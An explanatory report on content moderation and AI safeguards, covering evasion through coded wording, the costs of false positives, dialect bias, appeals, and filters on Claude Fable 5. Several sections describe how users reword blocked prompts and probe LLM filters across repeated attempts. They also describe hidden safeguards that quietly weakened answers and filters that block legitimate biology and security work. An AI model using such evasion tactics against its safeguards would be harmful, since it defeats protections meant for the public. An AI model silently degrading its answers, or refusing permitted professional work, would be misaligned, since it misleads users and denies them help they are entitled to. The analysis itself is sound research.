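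The loss in quality can be fairly modest when safeguards send a task to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex tasks. Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those that its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks were sent to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% on the whole test, so it did at least as well as usual on the tasks it took over. The gap between the two pass rates may partly reflect differences between the tasks, since the safeguards didn't select them at random.

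A late handover also delays the answer. If a classifier stops the 800-token answer after 300 tokens, the user has already waited six seconds. A second model writing at the same speed takes another 16 seconds to answer from the beginning, bringing the total to 22. If the classifier had flagged the request itself, the second model could have started almost at once.

Anthropic's billing rules distinguish between requests that its classifiers block before any output and answers that they stop midway, so both happen in practice. Neither help page gives the share of each, so it is impossible to work out how much checking during generation now adds to checking the request.

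## How do people adapt, and does timing change what they can evade?

People disguise what they write whether a platform acts before or after publication. Timing mainly changes how soon they learn that a wording has failed, and therefore how many alternatives they can try. Researchers have documented evasion in both cases, but the platforms they studied differ too much to show which timing people evade more.

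### Four ways to respond

Someone who gets a warning or has a post removed can make the content acceptable, or reword it so that a filter misses it but readers still understand it. They can also post nothing or take the content to another service.

A platform that only counts detected violations can't tell these responses apart. If its classifier detects 40 fewer insults a day, 40 people may have become politer, or they may have changed a few letters to evade it, which doesn't help the people they insult.

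Trials on social platforms give partial figures for most of the four responses:

| Response | After early action | After late action |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Twitter users made about 7 in 100 flagged replies inoffensive | Facebook commenters' detected violations fell by about half in the week after a deletion and warning |
| Cosmetic rewording | Twitter users disguised or abbreviated words in about 6 in 100 flagged replies | Some Instagram and TikTok communities use coded terms, but no trial gives a rate |
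| Silence | Twitter users cancelled 9% of flagged replies, and Reddit users submitted 13% fewer posts | Facebook commenters posted about a third less in the week after a deletion and warning |
| Moving elsewhere | The Twitter and Reddit trials didn't measure it | People spent more time on unfiltered sites when a browser extension hid toxic posts |

On Twitter, cosmetic rewording was almost as common as real improvement, although this estimate comes from a sample of only 100 edits. The Facebook compliance figure may also include some cosmetic rewording.

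It is good when someone decides not to post a threat, but not when they are discouraged from asking a reasonable question. Moderators would probably have removed most of the drafts that people abandoned in the Reddit trial, but the figures don't show how many were acceptable.

People can also censor themselves before they write a draft that could be counted. Someone who knows that software checks each keystroke may never type what they wanted to say. Submissions fell in Facebook groups that began holding every post for approval, perhaps because people expected a wait or a refusal. Deleting posts after publication can discourage people in the same way, but the platform then sees only that they post less.

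### What a warning gives away

An immediate warning lets a well-meaning writer learn the rule while they can still follow it. Someone trying to evade the rule also learns from the warning that their wording fails and, if their next version goes through, which wording works.

How much explaining a rule helps people evade it depends on the rule. When r/AskReddit requires a question mark, the only way to pass the check is to do what the moderators want, so they lose nothing by explaining it. But a reply can score below a toxicity classifier's threshold and still be cruel, so more specific warnings give more help both to people who want to be civil and to people who only want a lower score.

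Roblox, a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children, gives very specific feedback. Its filter checks chat messages before they appear and replaces the offending parts with hash marks. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded about two million messages from 105,214 players in four games. The filter had masked text in 88,273 of them, or about 4%.

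To see how players adapted, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 people whose messages the filter had masked before. These players kept changing their wording and gradually refined it, and some seemed to be testing the filter's limits. The study shows that acting before anyone reads a message doesn't prevent evasion. It can't show how common evasion is, because the researchers chose people with a history of filtered messages. It also had no comparison group whose messages the filter hid silently.

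On Roblox, moving a conversation to another app can be part of the harm. An adult who wants to exploit a child may need the game's chat only to make contact before continuing on a private app. If a filter just makes that move happen sooner, the platform will record fewer violations, but the child will be no safer.

People learn less about what a platform blocks when it acts silently or after a delay. Suppose someone posts 20 versions of a banned message in an hour. If the platform accepts or blocks each one immediately, they can use each result to choose the next version. If it removes the violating versions together the next day, the results come too late for that. But the violating messages then stay up for a day, and an author who would have corrected the first one doesn't get the chance. If the platform hides posts without telling anyone, the author may learn nothing, which may be why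 silent hiding on Facebook had no measurable effect on later violations.

Acting afterwards can also reveal what is banned. When Instagram banned searches for certain tags, anyone could discover a ban by searching for the tag. A platform can also act early and reveal less, for example by naming the rule without marking the words that triggered the filter, but then an honest writer may not know what to change.

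### Coded vocabulary

The Instagram ban covered tags used by communities that promote eating disorders. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from these communities, dated 2011 to 2014, in *Thyghgapp*. After Instagram restricted the tags, people began to spell them differently, and the variants became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used these variants.

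The people who bothered to learn a new tag may have been the most committed from the start, so the ban didn't necessarily make them more committed. A dataset of surviving posts leaves out anyone who gave up or left.

*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the same cycle in short videos. Platforms ban terms, users invent others, and some of the meaning moves into images and sound, where a text filter can't detect it. The paper proposes datasets for studying this but doesn't measure how often it happens.

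Some coded terms are stable. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of potentially harmful teenage videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, found euphemisms that consistently stood for the same harmful acts. Moderators can learn these terms, but many are everyday phrases, so a filter that blocked them would also catch innocent videos.

Platforms can also easily mistake ordinary group language for evasion. According to *Digital mental health and hidden support* (2025), coded terms in TikTok's self-injury communities help members find one another as well as avoid removal. *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction* (2025) mapped TikTok hashtags about drugs and found 16 communities organised around shared themes rather than avoiding moderation. Recovery advocacy made up 33.9% of the content, and depictions of active drug use only 6.5%. TikTok may have removed some of the worst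 material or made it hard to find before the researchers collected it, but a platform that treated all these hashtags as evasion would hide a lot of support for recovery.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese and English posts, has a similar problem. The study collected 620,045 posts from gaming communities on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and Reddit. A language model then found toxic phrases in the posts about otome games, a kind of romance game. About 40% of the distinct toxic phrases on Weibo used slang, abbreviations or substitutions, compared with 23% on Reddit.

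Stricter moderation on Weibo might explain the difference, but so might the two languages or the fans' slang. Weibo also combines keyword blocking with later deletion, so even if moderation is the cause, the figures don't show whether people were trying to avoid blocking or deletion. Separating the two would require following the same people as a platform switched a term from one to the other.

### Disguise has a cost

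A disguised message is useful only if its readers understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tested this trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood, using 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. They altered each sentence in seven ways, each to five degrees, producing 700 versions. They then tested whether seven language models could detect the misinformation and, separately, whether the models could recover the original words.

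With GPT-4o-mini, one of these models, the detector missed half of the sentences when they contained an average of about 2.7 code words. The recovery rate fell below half with fewer than one code word per sentence, so the simulated reader failed before the simulated moderator did. By the paper's estimates, the same was true of four of the seven kinds of disguise. With one kind, detection failed slightly earlier than understanding, and with the other two, neither fell below half within the range tested.

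This may make disguise look less useful than it is, because the same model was used for both roles and had no information about the community. Someone who has often seen a coded term understands it immediately. Disguise probably does little to hinder communication within a close group, but hinders it more when the author wants to reach strangers. A personal insult may not need much disguise, and its target can usually recognise a swear word with a letter missing.

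### What can a moderator guarantee?

Economists Scott Duke Kominers and Jesse Shapiro studied what moderation can achieve if people do everything they can to undo it. In their model, a *sender* posts something about a fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe or how to build a bomb. A *moderator* can block, flag or change the post. A *receiver* sees the result and decides what to do.

In the first version of *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies*, Kominers and Shapiro (2024) call a policy *opaque* if the receiver doesn't know what it is and may not trust the moderator's motives or information. Publishing the rules isn't enough to make a policy transparent in their sense, because people must also believe the moderator applies them faithfully.

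Blocking a false claim under an opaque policy can backfire, because a reader who suspects the platform of protecting an industry may take the block as proof that the claim was true. Blocking a practical detail is safer. If someone posts that an official is corrupt and gives the official's home address, hiding the address may strengthen readers' belief in the corruption, but they still don't know where the official lives.

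The model uses a number γ, between 0 and 1, for how much the practical detail matters. On a scale where acting on a true claim with the right detail is worth 1 to the reader, the smallest worst-case loss that a moderator can guarantee while ever blocking anything is

1 − γ.

If γ is 0.9, readers lose at most 0.1 compared with seeing the original post, whatever they believe about the moderator. If γ is 0, only that belief matters, and they could lose as much as 1.

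A later version, Kominers and Shapiro (2026), in *Robust Content Moderation*, asks more generally when moderation changes what happens in a way that nobody can undo. Let θ be the fact, σ the sender's way of turning it into a post, μ the moderator's policy and α the receiver's way of acting on what they see. The outcome is then

α(μ(σ(θ))).

Write μ₀ for leaving the post alone. The policy μ is *robust* if the receiver can't find some other way of acting, α′, that restores the original outcome:

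α′(μ(σ(θ))) = α(μ₀(σ(θ))) for every θ.

(Each step can involve chance, in which case the two sides are probabilities of actions.) Results the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s imply that a policy can be robust only if it *removes information*, meaning that nobody can work out from the moderated version everything the original revealed about the fact.

Blocking a post doesn't always keep people from learning what it said. If a platform hid a rumour only when it was true, the post's absence would confirm the rumour. Kaushik and Hasan found that on Roblox, the intent of a masked message was often still clear from the rest of the message.

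If senders can adapt too, the condition is stricter, because the moderator has to remove the information from every form in which they might send it. Deleting plainly worded bomb instructions isn't robust if the sender can disguise them in a way the receiver can decode, or if the receiver can get them from a service the moderator doesn't control.

The model doesn't vary timing, since the moderator always acts before the receiver sees anything. But the result implies that the moderator has to act before anyone reads the text, because deleting instructions can't remove information from people who have already read them. Holding a finished post for review would work as well as interrupting the draft.

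### A guarantee is different from an average

A reconsideration notice removes no information, so it isn't robust by this standard. Twitter users could ignore the notice and usually did, but it still reduced offensive replies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what people could do, because the trial measured average behavior.

Suppose 100 people draft an abusive reply, 90 in a moment of anger and 10 because they are determined to hurt someone. A notice persuades nine of the angry people to cancel, but none of the determined ones. The number of abusive replies falls by 9%, but all ten determined people still post theirs.

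The distinction between being able to undo an intervention and actually doing so also applies to labels on false claims. In the model, a distrustful reader can ignore a fact-checker's label. But Kominers and Shapiro also cite survey experiments in which people found labelled claims less credible, and in one of these the effect held even for people with relatively little trust in fact-checkers.

The theorem also doesn't apply when a moderator wants to keep hateful wording off the site, rather than stop readers from acting on information, because deleting the wording is enough. Much of the abuse in the Twitter and Facebook trials is of this kind, so the theorem is weak evidence against reconsideration notices. The trials are equally weak evidence that a notice would stop someone looking for a way to build a weapon.

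The choice between the two standards depends on how harm adds up. Preventing 10 of 100 insults is worthwhile. With instructions for a dangerous weapon, one successful evasion may be enough to cause the harm, so an average reduction is much less reassuring.

### Repeated attempts on a language model

When a language model visibly stops or refuses, the person gets feedback and can try again. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) found people doing this with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In the 254 comments analysed, from 41 videos, some people shared ways to reword a blocked prompt, while others discouraged misusing images of real people.

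The comments show that people can learn from other users' failed attempts as well as their own, but they don't show how often the advice worked or how many users followed it.

Timing affects how much a user can learn from a single attempt. If a streaming classifier cuts off an answer that is already on screen, the user can see roughly where it became unacceptable. If a filter checks the full response and withholds all of it, the user learns only that something failed. Developers can reduce this difference by holding text back during streaming and giving the same general refusal wherever the problem occurred, but people with innocent questions then get less help rephrasing them.

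Developers can also limit how often someone tries. If each new wording independently had a 2% chance of getting through, 50 attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one success, while five would give about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who learns from each refusal may do better than these figures, though a limit leaves them less opportunity to learn. Repeating the same hopeless request will do worse. If the limit is five attempts per account, someone who opens ten accounts still gets 50, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get or the developer can link them.

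Account-level review examines the pattern of requests from an account, so no single request has to be conclusive. A chemistry student might trigger a filter twice in a term, while someone probing it might trigger it 40 times in an evening on the same subject. The review can also happen later, without telling the person which wording raised suspicion.

If a filter flagged 0.05% of an innocent user's exchanges at random, the chance of five or more flags in 1,000 exchanges would be only about 1 in 6,000. But flags aren't random. A toxicologist may trigger the filter every working day, so a reviewer needs to consider what the person was asking as well as the number of flags. Review is also too slow to stop an attempt that succeeds the first time, which is a reason to combine it with a filter that acts before the user sees the answer.

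None of this stops someone from switching to another model. Kominers and Shapiro point out that language models can readily encode and decode disguised text, which makes them harder to moderate than people. They are also easier to moderate in one way, because a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model can't reveal it, however someone words the request. In practice, finding and removing all of that material is hard and can make the model's other answers worse.

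## What do false positives cost at each stage?

Most messages break no rule, so even an accurate filter can flag more acceptable messages than harmful ones. Suppose 0.5% of a million messages violate a rule, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 4,500 violations and 9,950 acceptable messages, so only 31% of the messages it flags are violations. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the wrongly flagged messages and how much harm the platform can still prevent.

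### One filter, four actions

If the platform shows a reconsideration notice, people who did nothing wrong lose a few seconds and may feel insulted, but they can still post. If they cancelled as often as Twitter users did, about 900 acceptable messages would never appear. That is probably an overestimate, because Twitter's raters judged 95% of flagged replies toxic, and people with nothing to reconsider presumably cancel less often.

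If the platform blocks the draft instead, everyone it wrongly flags has to reword an acceptable message or give up. They have nothing to fix and must guess which words set off the filter. Some of the drafts that people abandoned in the Reddit trial may have been wrongly flagged.

Removal takes down 9,950 acceptable messages, some of which readers have already answered. The writers can appeal, but if only a tenth do, at most 995 messages are restored.

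When a filter wrongly stops a language model's answer, the person loses help they needed. They can often rephrase the request or try another model, which is easy after a single question but harder in the middle of a long programming task.

### When is an imprecise filter worth using?

A simple expression can compare these actions. Let *H* be the harm a violation does if nobody acts, *s* the share of that harm already done before the action, *e* the share of the remaining harm that the action prevents, and *C* the cost of acting on an acceptable message. As before, *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of violations caught and *f* the share of acceptable messages wrongly flagged. The expected cost per message is then

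b × H × [1 − r × e × (1 − s)] + (1 − b) × f × C.

The first part is the harm that still happens, and the second is the cost of false positives. Without a filter, the cost would be b × H. The filter is therefore worth using if its precision is higher than

C / [C + e × (1 − s) × H].

The next table applies this to the filter above. Most of the values are invented, but two are based on earlier evidence. The notice prevents 16% of the harm, which matches the share of flagged replies that Twitter users cancelled or cleaned up. Removal happens after a day, by which time a Facebook post has had about three quarters of its engagement.

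| Action | H | s | e | C | Precision needed | Harm prevented minus cost of errors, per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about an insult | 10 | 0 | 16% | 0.1 | 6% | +6,205 |
| Blocked draft of an insult | 10 | 0 | 80% | 3 | 27% | +6,150 |
| Removal of an insult after a day | 10 | 75% | 100% | 3 | 55% | −18,600 |
| Stopped answer with dangerous instructions | 1,000 | 0 | 80% | 3 | 0.4% | +3,570,150 |

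The notice and the block have almost the same net benefit. The block prevents five times as much harm, but each false positive does 30 times as much harm. If only 0.1% of messages violated the rule, precision would fall to about 8%, and only the notice would still be worthwhile.

Removal does badly here because it comes so late. If the platform removed the insult before anyone read it, the precision needed would drop from 55% to 23%, and the same filter would be good enough. But waiting can make decisions more accurate, because people have time to review them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models this trade-off by counting the classifier's mistakes, the losses from posts that nobody reviews and the losses from delay when too many posts are waiting. Sending every doubtful post to a reviewer lengthens the queue, so harmful posts stay up longer.

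Stopping the answer requires so little precision because the assumed harm, *H*, is enormous. A large enough *H* can justify almost any number of false alarms, and nobody can reliably measure *H* for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Precision on real tweets

The real base rate can be lower than 0.5%. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful.

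No threshold gave the classifiers both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, had high recall but very low precision. The highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones. In a million tweets, a filter would therefore have to flag about 32,000 to catch 1,450 hateful ones, and that precision of roughly 4.5% is too low even for the notice in the table.

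However, many of the other flagged tweets were offensive without being hateful. Among the 0.5% with the highest scores, 38% used profane or aggressive language but didn't attack a protected group. Flagging these would be correct for a notice about rudeness but wrong for a filter that removes hate speech. This partly explains the higher precision in Twitter's audit.

False positives also take up moderators' time, even if the filter removes nothing. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a toxicity model that only reported comments to the moderators of a Reddit community. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because so many of the reports were wrong.

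### What disappears from a debate

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can distort a discussion if people talk about some subjects more angrily than others. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) simulated this with 5 million US political tweets. They converted each tweet into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then removed the most toxic tweets and measured how the distribution of the remaining embeddings differed from the original.

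Their measure, the *Bhattacharyya distance*, increases when either the average or the spread of the embeddings changes. For a single number instead of 768, its standard form is

(m₁ − m₂)² / (8v) + ½ × ln[v / √(v₁ × v₂)].

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after removal, v₁ and v₂ are the variances (a measure of spread), and v is the average of v₁ and v₂. If the average stays the same and the variance falls from 1 to 0.8, the first part is zero and the second is about 0.003. Removing tweets at random barely changes either part.

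Removing tweets that scored above 0.8 for toxicity took out 3% of the sample, but distorted the discussion about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, which took out 6% of the tweets. About 96% of the distortion came from the remaining tweets being less varied. Tweets insulting politicians were the most affected, but the filter also removed many tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter.

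This doesn't mean that four topics vanished, or that the lost tweets were as valuable as four topics. The measure counts the loss of an unusual threat the same as that of an unusual argument. It also leaves out how people would react. Some might speak more freely once the abuse had gone.

Habibi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, reword tweets that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The tweets' average score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and replacing them distorted the discussion less than removing them. Rewording helped more at lower thresholds, because the most toxic tweets often contained little besides insults.

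This was a simulation, and nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets to accept the new wording. When Twitter let people revise flagged replies, most sent them unchanged. A platform could publish the rewording without asking, but it would then attribute words to people who hadn't chosen them.

Rewording could also change what someone claimed. One tweet accused the Prophet Muhammad of specific crimes, and the reworded version said only that he "has been described in various ways". The average similarity between originals and rewordings was 0.97 out of 1, but this is weak evidence that rewording preserved the meaning, because features common to most texts strongly influence such scores.

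### Whose messages get flagged

Some groups are more likely than others to have acceptable messages flagged. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019 research, classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans offensive as tweets by others. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

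The problem comes partly from the people who label the training examples. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Classifiers can also learn to treat identity terms as signs of abuse. If most training examples containing the word "gay" are insults, a classifier may flag people who use it to describe themselves. This may be one reason a popular scoring service rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

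Much of this research is several years old, but Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used model still scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as Standard American English. That ratio may not hold for wrongly flagged messages, because the number flagged also depends on the filter's threshold. If the average scores were 0.05 and 0.09, a filter with a threshold of 0.8 might flag very few messages in either dialect.

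People who describe or criticise racism face a similar problem. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) notes that most commercial toxicity models aren't designed to tell a racist remark from an account of one. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers flagged tweets that only quoted or mentioned hate, and that the classifiers did especially badly in non-European languages.

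Penalties that build up can make these differences much larger. Suppose two people each write 100 acceptable messages, and a filter wrongly flags 1% of messages like the first person's and 2% of those like the second's. If errors are independent and three flags lead to a suspension, the first person has about an 8% chance of suspension and the second about 32%, so doubling the error rate roughly quadruples the risk. A dismissible notice doesn't have this effect unless the platform counts it towards a penalty.

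### What appeals reveal

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people appeal a platform's decision about their content or account, starting with the platform itself. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they fully or partly reversed 39% of 45.3 million decisions. The rate was 46% at TikTok and 10% at YouTube. The total also includes shopping services, and the rate was above 90% at Google Shopping and the online retailer SHEIN.

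Smaller services also reverse many decisions on appeal. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that 43% of user appeals at Tumblr succeeded, or 52% excluding duplicates.

These aren't error rates for moderation as a whole, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of the company's enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means 8–9% of its actions were mistakes. Meta estimates precision by having people check samples of the content it has acted on, so the result doesn't depend on who appeals.

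A platform can reverse 40% of the removals that users appeal even if only 9% of all its removals were mistakes. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, including 90 by mistake. If users appeal 20% of the mistaken removals and 3% of the correct ones, the platform receives 45 appeals. It reverses 18 of them, or 40%, and the other 72 mistakes stand.

Mistakes are an even smaller share of everything people post, but there could still be many of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter. If it wrongly removed 0.05% of 200 billion items, for example, that would be 100 million mistakes.

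Few people take a dispute beyond the platform. Maynard counted about one case before an independent body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reviewed nearly 600 removals between April 2025 and March 2026 and overturned 52% of them, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). It also reviewed decisions to leave reported content up and overturned 63% of those. Simply making filters stricter or more lenient would therefore fix some of these mistakes but add others.

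Maynard also found that 85.5% of the independent bodies' decisions went against the platform, but many of these may have been procedural. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of all decisions favored the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content.

The centre took an average of 65 days to decide. Posts get most of their engagement in the first two days, so a post restored after two months has missed most of its potential readers, though restoring it can still clear its author's record.

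### When safeguards block legitimate work

Language-model developers have accepted many false positives to prevent rare but serious misuse. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, and the new safeguards covered more subjects, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges flagged in Anthropic's earlier test.

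An average over all users also hides how much the safeguards affect particular professions. The safeguards blocked almost all biology requests at launch, so a biologist would have met the filter constantly while most other users never saw it. Anthropic argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The last row of the table follows this reasoning, with a very large potential harm justifying low precision.

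Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. These reports don't show how often either happened. In August, Anthropic loosened the filter for everyday health and educational questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. The company said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

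Under Anthropic's rules, blocking a vaccine researcher isn't necessarily a false positive, because the rules deliberately cover *dual-use* work, which could be beneficial or harmful. A classifier could therefore have perfect precision and still block a lot of legitimate research.

Cybersecurity has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, says that newer safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. The detailed figure is for all interventions per session in the company's coding tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, not from better classification. The safeguards still redirected penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

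The announcement also gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to approved users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. If the safeguards caused the whole gap, they reduced the number of tasks completed by about one in 12. The effect could be much larger for someone who works on security all day.

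### Errors that nobody appeals

People can contest a mistake only if they know about it. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against helping to develop advanced language models. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), these would make the model's answers less effective without telling the user or switching to another model. The company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

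Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and describes the hidden safeguards as the damaging part. A researcher who got a poor answer because of a hidden safeguard might have given up on a good idea or spent days looking for a mistake in their own work. Anthropic abandoned the hidden approach after researchers protested.

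When a platform silently hides a post, its author may likewise never find out. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about demoted posts only in March 2026, and people still have to notice the demotion before they can dispute it. A writer whose draft is blocked knows what happened, but there is no published post to restore. If the writer gives up, the mistake won't appear in appeal statistics.

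Bias in a model's training is even harder to notice. Developers often use *reward models*, which score possible answers, to teach a language model what people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for texts in African American Language, and often scored these texts lower than equivalents in White Mainstream English. A language model trained with such a reward model might learn to avoid the dialect without triggering a filter.

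Anthropic lets people appeal account bans, but the appeal figures don't measure how often its filters wrongly stop an answer. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but there was only one appeal for every 29 bans. The accounts with no appeal may include many fake ones whose owners had no grounds to appeal, as well as those of people who moved to another service.

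### Vetted access, human review and audits

Vetted access can help professionals whose work the rules deliberately block, which a better classifier can't do. Anthropic has one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and both give approved users looser safeguards. Wrongly blocking these users does serious harm and they are unlikely to misuse the model, so by the expression above, a filter needs higher precision to be worth using on them. Vetting also has drawbacks. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to certain US organisations, and students or independent researchers may find it hard to prove that their work is legitimate. An attacker who took over an approved account would also get the looser safeguards.

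Platforms can have people check flagged posts before acting on them. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system that ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much engagement they had, then sent the top ones to moderators. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The simulation assumed that moderators acted soon after a tweet was posted. Moderators would also make mistakes, since even the trained annotators only moderately agreed on which tweets were hateful.

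Moderators can also write rules for when to trust a classifier, as *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* proposes. For example, a community might let the classifier act on comments containing certain insults but not on discussions of racism.

A company can find mistakes that nobody appeals by checking a random sample of everything its filters flag, including hidden posts, blocked drafts and stopped answers. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a version of this for its enforcement actions, in which two people may label the same item and a third settles any disagreement. Meta publishes only overall averages, which can't show whether errors affect speakers of some languages or dialects more than others. Auditing blocked drafts would require platforms to keep text people never published, so they would need to ask permission or delete it soon after the check.
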